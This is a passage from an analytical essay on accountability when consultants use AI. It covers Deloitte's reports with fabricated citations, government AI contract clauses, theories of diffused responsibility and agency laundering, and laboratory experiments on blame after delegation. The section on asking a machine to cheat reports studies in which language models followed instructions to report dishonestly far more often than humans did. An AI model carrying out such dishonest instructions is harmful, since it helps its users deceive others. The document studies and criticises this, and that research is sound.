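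The revised report, dated 26 September, disclosed the use of a language model. Deloitte's covering letter mentions only a disclosure of the approved tool for analysing code. It lists the corrected citations and the rewritten case summary as separate changes and connects neither to AI, though readers of the report could easily take the disclosure as an explanation for the false references.

Rishniw demanded the return of the final instalment of A$97,587.11, about 22% of the price. Deloitte repaid it and kept the remaining A$342,000 or so. Rishniw said that the payment depended on a report that met professional quality standards, and that Deloitte had admitted breaking its own policy on telling clients about AI. She cited no contract term about AI, which suggests that an ordinary quality requirement was enough to recover some of the money.

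The department treated the errors as a failure by Deloitte. Rishniw wrote that the department had expected "the highest level of quality assurance" and that the errors endangered both organisations' reputations. A spokesperson told Accounting Times that the substance of the review stood and its recommendations had not changed. Neither explained what checks the department had made before accepting the report. The department could reasonably expect accurate footnotes for A$440,000, but it was also relying on the report for assurance about a system that can stop people's income.

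It is unclear whether the errors were confined to the footnotes. In remarks quoted by Futurism, Rudge pointed out that the revised report sometimes replaced one false reference with five or more real ones, which suggested to him that the original claim had never been based on any particular source. If AI had only garbled the formatting of a real footnote, Deloitte should have been able to restore the original. Deloitte may instead have added sources to strengthen the report. According to a note on the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) page, another corrected version replaced the September one in February 2026.

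### The health workforce plan in Newfoundland and Labrador

Newfoundland and Labrador paid Deloitte about C$1.6 million for a ten-year hiring plan for its health system. In November 2025, a local news outlet reported that at least four of the plan's citations did not exist. According to The Independent's *Deloitte breaks silence on N.L. healthcare report*, Deloitte replied that it had not used AI to write the report but had "selectively used" it to support a small number of citations. The firm said it was "fully responsible for the quality of our work" but did not answer questions about a refund.

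Some of the false sources were cited for claims about policy choices the province had to make. CTV News describes one as a supposed study of the costs and benefits of recruiting health workers locally instead of from overseas. The claim it was cited for might still be true, but a minister choosing between those policies would have thought somebody had measured the difference.

The 2023 contract did not mention AI, according to The Canadian Press' *Newfoundland and Labrador overhauls procurement after report errors thought to be AI* (2026). Deloitte therefore chose the tool, and the province had not asked to be told about it. In March 2026 the health department was still "reviewing options related to compensation". It has since defended the plan, saying that the plan's main value lies in a forecasting model that the false citations did not affect.

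A resident, Chris Bruce, tried and failed to hold Deloitte to account through the provincial accounting regulator, according to *Deloitte used AI in $1.6M government report* (Brake, 2026). The regulator has authority over Deloitte LLP, the registered accounting firm, but the province had hired Deloitte Inc., a separate consulting company that uses the same brand without being subject to the same discipline. In May 2026, the regulator concluded that it had no jurisdiction because no member or registered firm had worked on the report.

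### Who answered to the people affected

In Australia, Deloitte had to answer to its client and, indirectly, to Parliament. The Senate Education and Employment Legislation Committee's *Supplementary Budget Estimates 2025–26* (2025) summary lists the report and consultants' use of AI among the subjects senators raised with officials on 9 October. Five days later Deloitte's chief executive, Joanne Gorton, wrote to apologise to the department's secretary, the department and the government, and accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed" (Deloitte, 2025). Officials later tabled the letter in the Senate. Gorton did not mention the unemployed people subject to the system, or the scholars whose names had appeared on invented works.

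At a hearing on 3 December, the department's secretary, Natalie James, said Finance was still investigating whether Deloitte had broken the government's Supplier Code of Conduct. *Deloitte partner exits over AI error-riddled report* (2025), an Australian Financial Review article reposted by amediadragon, adds that officials could seek more money from Deloitte if it had. Finance had also asked every federal agency that had hired Deloitte in the past year whether it had concerns. The partner responsible for the report was leaving the firm.

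The Department of Finance's *Integrity in Procurement* (2026) briefing explains that a supplier who breaks the code can lose a contract or be excluded from a tender. It notes that three reports to the Senate had recorded no breaches, but those reports cover only consultancy contracts worth at least A$2 million, so a breach on a A$440,000 contract would not appear in them.

This is more scrutiny than a consultant to a private company would normally face, and freedom-of-information requests made much of the correspondence public. But the scrutiny began only after an outside academic found the errors. Greens (2025), a statement by the party whose senators pursued the matter, reports that Finance admitted learning of them from the media.

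An unemployed person can appeal against the department if it wrongly stops her payments. The department made the decision, so it remains responsible to her even if it hired a consultant to review the system. She does not need to show that Deloitte's report influenced the decision, and there is no public evidence that the false references caused anyone to lose a payment. A patient in Newfoundland has no comparable remedy if a bad workforce plan leaves her hospital short of nurses. The plan contains no decision about her that she could appeal, and she would find it very hard to prove that a better plan would have shortened her wait.

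Patients and welfare recipients have to rely on the government to press the contractor for them, but a government that has adopted a report also has reasons to defend it. Emails obtained by Brake show that Newfoundland officials marked a draft media statement as "approved by" Deloitte, which then requested a small edit. The health minister rejected the statement and wrote her own. Her department says it consulted Deloitte only to confirm the timeline of its review. Even by that account, the province was checking its public response with the company it was supposed to be holding responsible.

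### Which AI clauses governments use

A government could use the contract to find out about a consultant's use of AI before the report arrives. In March 2025, three months after hiring Deloitte, the Australian government published model clauses for this purpose. AGS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) model clauses* (2025), a summary by the government's lawyers, gives the example of a consultant using AI to prepare reports. The clauses are optional, but the department and Deloitte could have added them when they amended their contract in June, before the final report.

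Newfoundland changed its contract templates ten days after the story broke and added a declaration form in January 2026. Other Canadian provinces ask for less. Alberta wants contractors to document their use of AI in case of an audit, while Ontario, Manitoba and British Columbia told The Canadian Press that they had no provisions.

The British and American rules are weaker on a contractor's own use of AI. The UK's Procurement Policy Note 017, from February 2025, provides optional questions for bidders. The US Office of Management and Budget's Memorandum M-25-22, from April 2025, mainly covers AI that federal agencies buy. The table compares how the four sets of rules treat AI that consultants choose themselves.

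| Rules | Must the consultant disclose it? | Must the government approve it? | Can the government check later? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia's model clauses | Yes, if the contract includes them | Yes, in writing, if the contract includes them | Yes, through the consultant's records |
| Newfoundland and Labrador's templates | Yes, when bidding | Not always, but it may refuse or change the use | Yes, by audit |
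| UK Procurement Policy Note 017 | Only if the buyer asks | No general requirement | Depends on the contract |
| US memorandum M-25-22 | Only if the agency decides to require it | No general requirement | Depends on the contract |

### Disclosure and prior approval

A disclosure clause requires the contractor to tell the principal that it uses AI and, if the clause is specific enough, for which tasks. *Province updated public procurement process days after Deloitte AI scandal exposed* (Brake, 2026) describes Newfoundland's form, on which bidders disclose "all intended or potential uses". Bidders fill it in before the work starts, but Deloitte's Australian team turned to AI for the citations at the end. The contractor therefore needs to update its declaration whenever it finds a new use. The team had also ignored Deloitte's internal policy on informing clients, so it might have ignored a contract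 term too, but the department could have enforced the contract term.

A consultant that tells its client it used AI adds only a modest risk of liability for the client. Under the EU's test for commissioned advertisements, knowing about the AI does not by itself make a client responsible for it. Disclosure matters more where liability depends on what the client knew or whether it acted carefully. A department that was told AI was completing the footnotes and published them without checking any would look worse than one that was told nothing. Checking the footnotes is still safer than refusing to ask about AI, which leaves the public with the same false report.

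Requiring prior approval gives the client more control. The Australian clause, quoted by the law firm DDG, requires a seller to "obtain the Buyer's prior written approval" before using AI to provide the service, and is broad enough to cover background research. *The DTA’s Model AI Clauses*, a commentary by the law firm Mallesons, warns that approving each use separately could delay a large project, and suggests that an agency consider approving a system for several uses at once. Broad approval would have been little help with the Deloitte report, because if the department had approved MyAssist for general office work, it would have consented to the citation task without knowing about it.

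Approving a contractor's use of AI also brings the client closer to being responsible for the tool. A client that chooses which AI its contractor may use, and for what, has started to make the decisions that define a deployer under the EU AI Act. The Australian department came even closer to that role because it licensed and hosted the code-analysis tool itself. Newfoundland's new powers to modify a contractor's use of AI, or to order it to disable a feature, could raise the same question where a similar law applies. A client can reduce the risk by requiring approval only for a few sensitive matters, such as confidential data or decisions about individuals, and requiring only disclosure for routine uses.

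### Human checking and audits

The Australian clauses require the seller to check that the AI's output is accurate and reliable. Mallesons doubts that a supplier can guarantee this, because errors are inherent in AI systems, but thinks the supplier can make sure that the finished report is accurate. A promise about the finished report is more useful, because Deloitte checked its AI output and could have argued that it had complied with a clause requiring checks, even though its report was wrong. A clause requiring a named person to open every cited source would be harder to satisfy without real checking. Opening the sources would also reveal references that an analyst had copied wrongly without using AI.

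Such a clause controls the quality of the work but leaves the choice of tools to the contractor, so it gives the principal little new responsibility for the AI. The principal also learns little about the AI from it. That may be acceptable to a government that cares only about accurate footnotes, but one worried about confidential data would also need disclosure.

Audit rights let the principal find out what happened after something has gone wrong. The Australian clauses require the seller to record which AI systems it used, how it used them and what data they handled. Mallesons notes that the seller must hand over these records only while it is still using AI for the contract, and suggests that agencies consider extending this duty. The journalist sent questions seven weeks after the date of Deloitte's report. By then the consultants had finished work on the citations, so under the standard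 wording the department might have had no right to the records. Newfoundland avoids this problem by reserving the right to assess AI risks at any time before or after awarding the contract.

In American negligence law, a power to inspect usually does not amount to control, though lawyers may worry that it does. Under the comment on section 414 of the Restatement (Second), the retained-control rule that might help the pedestrian in the delivery case, a general right to inspect the work, receive reports or order the work to stop is not enough. The greater danger is inspecting the work and ignoring the result, much as if the retailer in that case had renewed the contract despite complaints about the schedules.

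The Australian clauses' ban on named AI systems such as DeepSeek extends further down the supply chain, because a seller must keep those systems out of its subcontractors' work as well as its own. The ban reduces a security risk but would not have affected the Deloitte report, because OpenAI's models were not banned.

### Indemnities and liability caps

An indemnity is a promise to reimburse the other party for a loss. It gives the principal no knowledge of which AI the contractor uses and no control over the tool, so it should not by itself make the principal liable to anyone. Its value depends on the contractor's ability to pay and on any cap on how much the principal can recover.

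Suppose a consultant earns A$440,000 for a report and agrees to indemnify the government up to the amount of its fee. The report contains a serious AI error, and a court orders the government to pay A$2 million to people harmed by a decision based on the report. The consultant reimburses A$440,000, and taxpayers bear the remaining A$1.56 million. Without the cap, the consultant would owe the whole sum, but it would probably charge more for the work or buy more insurance. As in the delivery case, neither arrangement binds the injured people.

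A generous indemnity can make the government less careful, since it has less reason to spend time on disclosure forms and audits if the consultant will pay for everything. If the consultant's liability is capped at a low amount, the consultant has less reason to check its work, because the government will bear most of a large loss. The cap should therefore be high enough to make checking worthwhile for the consultant, which a refund of one instalment may not do.

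### The suppliers' argument about control

Suppliers argue that whoever can control a risk should bear it, and that this is often the buyer. JWS (2025), an Australian law firm, criticises the model clauses for overlooking the buyer's role. In many projects the buyer supplies the data and runs the systems that the AI draws on, which makes it hard for the seller to check the output or keep full records. The suppliers' argument is fair when a consultant runs an approved tool on the government's own cloud account and the government's data is wrong or its settings are faulty.

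A second Newfoundland report, the province's ten-year education plan, also contained false citations, but the client may have introduced them. The plan's two lead authors said the errors had probably entered the text inside government after they submitted their draft, and the education department appeared to accept this. A clause that made the authors pay for every error in the published version would have been unfair.

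The argument does not excuse Deloitte for its Australian footnotes. Its staff chose the tools, wrote the prompts and supplied the source list, and they could have looked up the books. The department could have too, but it was paying Deloitte to do so. Deloitte also stood to gain from the time AI saved. Tom Cooper, a business professor at Memorial University in Newfoundland, told The Canadian Press that governments should expect better reports in return for those savings, with more interviews and fuller accounts of the method.

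The contract can divide control in the same way, making the buyer responsible for its data and the systems it hosts, and the contractor responsible for the tools it chooses and the work it delivers. This is a sensible way to decide which of them bears a loss, but a person harmed by the report may not be able to tell which of them made the mistake.

### Why contracts do not protect outsiders

A contract normally gives rights only to the parties that made it. The department could demand its final instalment back from Deloitte, but an unemployed person had no claim under the contract, even if the report had badly affected her.

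The welfare recipient could try to sue the consultant for negligence, but courts are reluctant to make advisers liable to everyone their advice might affect. In 1997 the High Court of Australia held in *Esanda Finance v Peat Marwick Hungerfords* that auditors did not owe a lender a duty of care merely because they could foresee that it would rely on the accounts they had audited. Her position is weaker than the lender's in one respect, because she never relied on Deloitte's report and probably never read it. She would have to persuade a court to recognise a duty based on the consultant's influence over the department.

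If she succeeded, a cap in the contract would not bind her, but a statutory cap might limit her damages. Deloitte's Australian letters carry the notice "Liability limited by a scheme approved under Professional Standards Legislation". Such schemes limit the damages that members of a profession owe for most civil claims, though not for death or personal injury. They can apply to claims by outsiders as well as clients.

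In England, the Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999 lets the parties to a contract give someone else the right to enforce one of its terms. A department could use it to let welfare recipients claim directly from a consultant whose AI error cost them money. But commercial contracts commonly exclude the Act. The consultant would also have to agree, and would probably charge the department for the risk of these claims.

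## The many-hands problem and experiments on delegated blame

Several people could have caught the false citations in Deloitte's Australian report, including the consultants who ran the software, the staff who reviewed its output and the officials who accepted the report. None of them did, and it is hard to say how much blame each deserves. The political theorist Dennis Thompson named this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980).

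Thompson examined the excuses that officials make and asked when each should count, rather than concluding that nobody is responsible. A firm that outsources work can make most of the same excuses, so his criteria help to decide when the firm shares the blame for a tool it did not choose.

### Thompson's test for individual responsibility

A common response to the problem is to hold whoever is at the top responsible for everything. According to anonymous student notes on his article, Wikisum's *Thompson*, Thompson objected that leaders have imperfect control over the people below them. He also noted that politicians accept "full responsibility" rather easily, because this tends to end the inquiry and does them little harm. If the retailer's chief executive publicly took the blame for the pedestrian's injury, reporters might never ask who had set the half-hour delivery windows.

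Another response is to blame the whole organisation, or everyone in it equally. A dispatcher who complained about the schedules then gets as much blame as the manager who ignored her.

Thompson preferred to judge each person separately by two criteria, which he explains more fully in *Designing Responsibility* (2017). The person's act or omission must have been a cause of the outcome, and the person must not have acted in ignorance or under compulsion.

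The causal criterion is easy to meet because it normally requires only that the outcome would not have happened without the person's act, which may be true of dozens of people. Deciding whose contribution mattered most also requires judging what each of them ought to have done. In Thompson's example, an oil executive's failures contributed less to a spill than the rig crew's mistakes, but the executive may still be one of the most important causes if those failures were a dereliction of duty.

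Thompson also rejects the excuse that somebody else would have done the same. If that excuse works for one person, it works for everyone else involved, and nobody is responsible. A delivery firm could say that a competitor would have accepted the retailer's terms, and the retailer could say that any delivery firm would have used similar software. Thompson's view allows neither as a defence, even if both were true.

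Ignorance excuses a person only if it was neither deliberate nor negligent. An executive can be responsible for a mistake he did not foresee if he should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely. Thompson's example is strong incentives to finish a job quickly, which make people more likely to neglect safety. The retailer is in much the same position. It had never heard of the scheduling tool, but a retailer that fines its contractor for every late parcel can foresee that vans will speed.

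Compulsion is a weaker excuse than people think. An official who says "I had no choice" usually means that all his choices were bad, and he is still responsible for the one he made. The delivery firm could have told its drivers to ignore impossible schedules, although it might have lost its main customer. That pressure reduces the firm's blame and is a reason to examine the retailer's role more closely.

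The retailer is therefore responsible under Thompson's criteria more often than it is liable under the independent-contractor rule. But a court could not use the criteria to decide how much the retailer should pay. In *The Problem of Many Hands* (2004), a later version of the argument, Thompson says that one official can be more responsible than another without owing a proportionate share of compensation. He was also writing mainly about people inside organisations. Applying his criteria to two separate companies seems reasonable, but the contract between them makes it easy for each to stop asking about the other's work.

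Some philosophers think Thompson overstated the problem. In *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, Braham and van Hees (2009) argue that claims about responsibility going missing "in principle" are too hasty and come mostly from the method used to look for it. Thompson moved somewhat in the other direction, and by 2017 he thought that even after a careful search for culprits, a disaster could be far larger than the sum of everyone's faults.

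Thompson's solution was to make particular people responsible for finding structural defects in the organisation and correcting them, or at least recommending corrections. They would be to blame if they failed to do so. They would need to know the organisation well and also be independent of it, and Thompson admits that these requirements conflict. A retailer could give one manager the job of finding out how its contractors plan their routes. The company could then no longer excuse itself by saying that nobody had asked, because asking would be that manager's job. Its lawyers might object that closer supervision increases the risk of liability for retained control, so the moral and legal advice could differ.

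### Nissenbaum's four barriers

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the many-hands problem to computing and identified three other barriers to accountability. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which she co-wrote, examines how machine learning has changed these barriers.

The many-hands problem was already a serious barrier to accountability in 1996. Teams of programmers wrote separate parts of a system, and the system depended on other companies' programs and on hardware that could also fail. Machine learning adds people who choose the data, define the task, train the model and monitor it afterwards. Many developers also start from another company's general-purpose model, which is itself the work of many people.

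Nissenbaum's next barrier was the habit of treating bugs as a natural hazard for which nobody is to blame. Machine learning makes this excuse more plausible because some error is normal. Cooper and colleagues imagine a skin cancer detection system expected to be 94% accurate. If it examines 1,000 patients, the developer would expect about 60 wrong results. The developer can call each of them unavoidable, and may say the same when accuracy later falls because of poor design.

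People also use the computer as a scapegoat, as Air Canada did when it called its chatbot a separate legal entity. Nissenbaum compared this to blaming a shooting on the bullet, which plays a causal part but has no intentions. The last barrier, ownership without liability, arises when software companies claim every right of ownership over a program but use the licence to disclaim responsibility for what it does.

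Outsourcing gives a principal a better scapegoat than the computer, because a contractor can be at fault and often is. The retailer may be telling the truth when it says that the delivery firm chose a bad tool. That statement misleads only if it stops people from asking what the retailer contributed.

Cooper and colleagues borrow an account of accountability from the political scientist Mark Bovens, in which one party must explain itself to a forum that can question it, judge it and perhaps impose a sanction. The forum might be a regulator, a court, a legislature or a journalist. The party that has to answer need not have caused the harm. It may be better placed to explain what happened or to pay, and Cooper and colleagues give the example of officials who buy AI systems for governments. On this view, a principal can owe the public an explanation even when its contractor is mostly at fault.

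### The accountability horizon

Nissenbaum mostly had in mind a company that assembled a finished program, even if some of the parts came from elsewhere. In *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) argue that this picture is out of date. Software now often consists of online services that different companies continue to run and control after the product is in use. They mention exam-monitoring software, bought by universities, that repackages Amazon's facial recognition. If the facial recognition performs poorly on students with darker skin, the monitoring software will too. The university may notice only when students complain, and may not know which company's system is at fault.

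Cobbe and colleagues call the limit of what a company can see along such a chain its accountability horizon. A company generally knows whom it deals with directly, and perhaps whom those firms deal with, but little beyond that. The retailer knows the delivery firm and could probably learn who sells the scheduling tool. It is unlikely to know whose traffic data or model the vendor uses. The vendor, in turn, may know nothing about the retailer's fines for lateness.

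This is a problem for any law that relies on companies to assess risks. To assess the scheduling tool properly, a company would need to know how the vendor built it and how the delivery firm's customers put pressure on its drivers, and possibly no single company knows both. The chain can also change from one use to the next, because software may send data to different services depending on what it finds. Cobbe and colleagues conclude that risk management is arguably the wrong approach for AI that companies supply this way.

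AI supply chains involve many companies. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) started with 36 developers of large models and searched public documents for their business relationships. They identified about 9,700 organisations from more than 13,000 documents. The map is most complete around the big developers, and it leaves out private deals that don't appear in public documents. It would help a regulator see which firms many others depend on, but it probably wouldn't show the pedestrian which scheduling tool a small delivery firm had subscribed to.

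However, a principal can partly choose how far along the chain it sees. Medicare officials can see into an insurer's contractors because the contract gives them a right to inspect the systems. The retailer could ask for a similar right, or ask the delivery firm what software it uses. Cobbe and colleagues point out that such measures may reveal only one or two steps of the chain. That might be enough for the retailer, which can learn that the schedules are too tight without knowing who trained the model. Under Thompson's rule about ignorance, a firm that chose not to ask has a poor excuse, unlike one that could not have found out.

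Companies can also shape the chain to their advantage. Cobbe and colleagues describe large AI providers that offer most customers non-negotiable standard terms, which let the provider change or withdraw the service at will and disclaim liability for what happens when people use it. Providers also tend to describe themselves as mere processors under data protection law, even when they use customers' data for their own purposes. Some send work such as data labelling to countries where labour is cheaper and privacy laws are weaker.

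These examples concern the companies that supply AI, and they do not prove that principals hire contractors to avoid blame. Even suppliers' motives are hard to separate, since a company might send data labelling abroad only for the lower wages. Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, suggest that much of the AI supply chain grew without an overall plan. They think this led people to assume that each participant had minimal responsibility, which benefits the more powerful firms and puts others at risk. A firm can therefore benefit from confusion about responsibility that it did not cause.

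A Jotwell review of Cobbe and colleagues' paper accepts that it may sometimes be impossible to tell which company or combination of companies caused a particular result. It adds that the law has faced this difficulty before and that older tools, including joint and several liability, could still help. But that rule helps the pedestrian only against firms that are themselves liable, and the retailer usually isn't.

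### Agency laundering

Confusion about responsibility is sometimes deliberate. In *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, Rubel, Castro and Pham use "agency laundering" for cases in which someone obscures their responsibility by letting a process, a person or a machine carry out some of the action. The name comes from money laundering, where criminals hide illegal income by mixing it with legal income.

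In their first example, which involves no technology, the head of a university department wants to abolish a subject and has the authority to do so, but does not want to face the colleagues who teach it. She gives the decision to a committee whose members she knows will vote for abolition. When the teachers complain, she tells them the committee made the decision.

The authors draw five conditions from this case. Someone launders her agency when:

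1. She is morally responsible for some area of activity.
2. She ensures that another person, process or thing plays a causal part in it.
3. She implies that this other party has some morally relevant quality, such as neutrality or reliability.
4. By doing so, she obscures how far she caused the result herself.
5. As a consequence, she fails to account properly for events she is responsible for.

The fifth condition separates laundering from honest delegation. Suppose the head of department wants the subject abolished and expects any committee to agree, but appoints one because she believes in democratic decisions. The result is the same, but here she only has to explain why she appointed a committee, and she can do so truthfully.

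Two retailers with the same delivery contract could differ in the same way, with only the second laundering its agency. The first leaves route planning to its delivery firm because the firm knows more about it. After the accident, this retailer discloses the delivery windows and the fines, and explains why it chose them. The second retailer knows that the schedules work only if the vans speed, but it tells the press that an independent contractor's system set the routes.

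A retailer that never asked about the schedules is harder to classify. If it did not think about them, its case looks more like ordinary diffusion of responsibility. But Rubel and colleagues say a company can be responsible for what it could have learned under reasonable conditions, not only for what it knew. A retailer that avoids asking so that it can later plead ignorance comes close to laundering.

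Their example from the Houston school district shows how a public body can do this with a vendor's software. From 2012 the district used a system called EVAAS, made by SAS, to estimate how much each teacher contributed to pupils' test results. In the first three years, the district removed 20% to 25% of the teachers whom the system rated ineffective. The method was proprietary, so teachers could not check their scores. The district also said it would not correct a mistake in one teacher's score, because it would have to pay to rerun the analysis for everyone, and other teachers' scores might change.

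When teachers sued, the district defended EVAAS as a reliable measure of pupils' progress. Rubel and colleagues reply that this was largely beside the point, since most studies find that teachers have only a small effect on such scores. The district had chosen the system and decided to dismiss teachers because of it, so it owed them a reason for that decision. The teachers persuaded a federal court that they had no fair way to challenge their scores. They could at least sue the district, because it was their employer.

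The concept does not cover every use of an algorithm to influence people. Uber's app reminds drivers that they are close to their earnings target, which may be manipulative, but the company's role is plain. Rubel and colleagues judge Uber's surge pricing differently. Uber tells drivers that fares will probably rise at a certain time and place, but the higher fares may disappear once enough drivers arrive. Its former chief executive Travis Kalanick said that the market set the price. The authors reply that Uber designed the payment system and sent the messages, so the market is not an adequate explanation.

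Rubel and colleagues also discuss the "responsibility gap", the philosopher Andreas Matthias's idea that some learning systems are so unpredictable that nobody has enough control to be responsible for what they do. They leave open whether such gaps exist, but warn that companies can use the idea as an excuse. If a manufacturer sells a robotic toy without testing whether it will knock over small children, its software's unpredictability does not explain why the company skipped the tests. Similarly, the retailer cannot explain its fines for lateness by saying that nobody could predict what the scheduling tool would do.

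Agency laundering is a moral charge, and it can apply to an organisation that has broken no other duty. It gives a victim no right to damages, but it does mean that a regulator or journalist should ask what the principal wanted from the contractor and knew about the likely result. An insurer that had asked its reviewer for stricter checks could not answer by saying only that the reviewer had set the approval threshold.

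### Experiments on hiring someone else to be selfish

Economists have run laboratory experiments to test whether delegation reduces blame and whether people delegate for that reason. Most are versions of the dictator game, in which one player decides how to divide some money and the recipient has to accept the result.

*Self-Interest through Delegation* (Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber, 2010) reports three such experiments. Some participants repeatedly decided for themselves how much to share with a recipient, while others hired agents to decide for them. Recipients received significantly less when agents decided, and in many cases close to nothing.

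The principals could hire an agent whose decisions suited them without asking anybody to be selfish, and an agent who wanted to be hired had a reason to keep the recipient's share low. Contractors compete for work in a similar way. A retailer that always renews its contract with the cheapest and fastest delivery firm may get dangerous schedules without requesting them. The experiments support this account of how selfish results come about, but they involved small sums and human agents, and the published result concerns how much recipients received, not whom they blamed.

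### Whom people punish after delegation

Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, measured blame by letting people punish one another in a four-player game. The first player chose between a fair and an unfair division of money, or passed that choice to the second. The unfair division favored the first two players. With 20 tokens, for example, it might give them nine each and the other two players one each, while a fair division would give everyone five. The other two players could then punish either or both of the first two.

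The first two players always earned the same amount, whichever of them decided, so someone who cared only about the unequal result would have had no reason to treat them differently. Bartling and Fischbacher found that delegation shifted responsibility from the first player to the second, and that the prospect of shifting it could be a strong motive for delegating. They also proposed a simple measure of each player's responsibility, which performed better than measures based on dislike of inequality.

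This is the closest laboratory parallel to a principal that leaves its contractor free to choose. The second player could have chosen the fair division, so blaming that player was not unreasonable, but a contractor on a tight budget may not have a fair option.

*Shifting the Blame to a Powerless Intermediary* (Oexl, 2013) tested a situation in which delegating the decision made a fair result impossible, because the intermediary could choose only between two unfair ones. Players who delegated were still punished less than those who made an unfair choice themselves, and they earned more. The intermediary was punished more than when the first player chose directly. This extra punishment disappeared when the intermediary could only start a random draw between the two unfair results.

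The finding is bad for small contractors, because the public may blame a delivery firm for the schedule it chose even if the retailer's price and delivery windows left no safe way to do the work. The random draw is a more doubtful comparison. It suggests that a contractor that just switches on an AI tool might seem blameless, but people choose and configure these tools and may not regard their output as chance.

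The economist Lucas Coffman found a related effect in *Intermediation Reduces Punishment (and Reward)* (2011), where the punishers were third parties who had not lost any money. They punished a player less for keeping money from a poorer one if the transaction went through an intermediary, even when the intermediary was completely passive and when using one left the poorest player worse off. These punishers are more like newspaper readers than victims, so the result matters for a principal that worries about its reputation. A separate study found that an intermediary also reduced the reward people gave for charitable acts, so a principal that acts through an intermediary can receive less credit as well as less blame.

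### Asking a machine to cheat

In all of these experiments, the intermediary was a person. Nils Köbis and colleagues studied AI intermediaries in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), which reports 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants. In the main task, people earned more for reporting higher die rolls, so they could profit by lying. Some reported the results themselves, and others had a machine report for them.

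About 95% of people were honest when they reported for themselves. When they had to give a machine explicit rules for what to report, roughly 75% were honest. When they could set only a general goal, somewhere between accuracy and profit, between 12% and 16% were honest, and those who chose profit never had to tell the machine to lie.

The researchers also had people write instructions in ordinary language for large language models and for human agents. People did not consistently ask the machines to cheat more than they asked the humans to, but the machines were far more likely to carry out completely dishonest instructions. Explicit prohibitions on cheating reduced compliance but usually did not eliminate it.

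These results are more relevant to the contractor than to the principal, because each participant instructed the machine directly. A delivery firm that tells its scheduling tool to minimise late parcels sets the same kind of general goal, without having to tell anyone to break the speed limit. The studies also suggest that replacing a human dispatcher with software may remove someone who would have refused. They did not test whether observers blame a person less for harm done through a machine.

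The experiments described here each test one step of delegation. A principal could also give a vague instruction to a contractor, which then gives a vague goal to an AI tool. Each step might plausibly make selfish conduct easier and blame weaker, but the effects might not add up; for example, observers might be more suspicious of a long chain than of a short one. A closer test would let a principal hire a contractor that could use AI, and then ask observers whom they would punish, both with and without seeing the principal's instructions.

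### When the delegator still gets the blame

Using an intermediary can also backfire. In *Shifting blame*, Garofalo and Rott had either the decision maker or a spokesperson announce how money would be divided. Where shifting blame was possible, recipients punished both the decision maker and the spokesperson more often and more heavily if the spokesperson announced an unfair division. Garofalo and Rott attribute this to how the spokespersons delivered the news.

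The result does not contradict Bartling and Fischbacher, because the spokesperson took over only the announcement, not the decision. But it suggests that blame-shifting has a limit. A principal that makes the important choices and has its contractor explain them may be blamed more, at least if people can see who decided. When AI use is outsourced, people often cannot see this, so a principal whose instructions stay confidential is better placed to avoid blame than the decision maker in this experiment.

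Formal responsibility also affects whether people delegate. An article for the World Economic Forum, *With great power, comes great responsibility* (2016), describes experiments in which people had to choose between unappealing options. They were willing to hand the choice to anyone who could take responsibility for it, even someone with no relevant expertise. But they were less likely to delegate if they remained officially responsible for the outcome. They also avoided delegating to people of lower status, because they expected to bear the responsibility anyway.

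This is some evidence for rules like Medicare's, which keep an insurer responsible for any work it outsources. Such a rule leaves the insurer free to hire a better or cheaper contractor, but reduces the benefit of hiring one to take the blame. However, the participants were individuals making single decisions, and a company may respond more to the size and likelihood of a penalty than to the discomfort of being held responsible.

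## Contracting out in hazardous waste and oil shipping

A large penalty has little effect on a firm that could never pay it. A company can benefit from this, knowingly or not, by giving risky work to a contractor with few assets. Such a contractor has less reason to be careful. Economists have studied the problem since the 1980s, mostly in industries that handle toxic chemicals or crude oil, where one accident can cost more than a small firm is worth.

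### Why a poor contractor picks the cheaper tool

Shavell (1986) explained in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that a firm with $30,000 treats a possible judgment of $100,000 as if it were one of $30,000, because it cannot lose more than it has. The firm therefore takes too little care, and it may also take on work that is too dangerous to be worth doing.

Suppose the retailer's deliveries carry a 1% chance each year of an accident that causes $10 million of harm, so the expected harm is $100,000 a year. A safer scheduling tool would cost an extra $60,000 a year and cut the chance to 0.2%, reducing the expected harm to $20,000. A retailer that ran its own vans and could pay for any accident would buy the tool, because the combined cost of the tool and expected accidents would be $80,000 a year, compared with $100,000 without it.

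The delivery firm has assets of $1 million and no insurance. With the cheaper tool, it has a 1% chance each year of losing everything, an expected loss of $10,000 a year. The safer tool cuts that loss to $2,000, but the firm must also pay the $60,000, for a total of $62,000, so it keeps the cheaper tool. An accident would leave the victims with $9 million unpaid, so their expected loss is $90,000 a year.

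The retailer can gain from this without knowing about it, because it may hire the delivery firm simply for its lower price. Accidents and safety cost the delivery firm $10,000 a year, compared with $80,000 for a retailer that does the work itself, so the delivery firm can charge up to $70,000 less.

The problem is somewhat smaller when liability depends on negligence. If the delivery firm were liable regardless of fault, it would need $7.5 million in assets before the safer tool was worth buying. If it were liable only for carelessness, and a court considered using the cheaper tool careless, $6 million would be enough because, as Shavell points out, taking proper care under a negligence rule removes liability altogether instead of only making it less likely. A firm with $1 million has far less than either amount.

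### Making the retailer or an insurer pay

One of Shavell's remedies is to extend liability to another party that has assets and can influence the firm causing the harm. If the retailer had to pay whatever the delivery firm could not, its expected bill would be $90,000 a year with the cheaper tool and $18,000 with the safer one. The safer tool would be worth $72,000 a year to the retailer, and the delivery firm would need only $52,000 to cover its extra costs. If the retailer paid $60,000 more for deliveries scheduled with the safer tool, both firms would be better off.

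This works only if the retailer can check which tool the delivery firm uses. Otherwise, the delivery firm can take the extra money and keep the cheaper tool. The retailer could instead pay a bonus for every year without a serious accident, but the safer tool raises the chance of such a year only from 99% to 99.8%. The bonus would therefore have to be $6.5 million to make the safer tool worth buying, and the delivery firm would collect it almost every year with either tool. The retailer would do better to hire a richer contractor or run the vans itself. The retailer's liability would still ensure that victims received their money.

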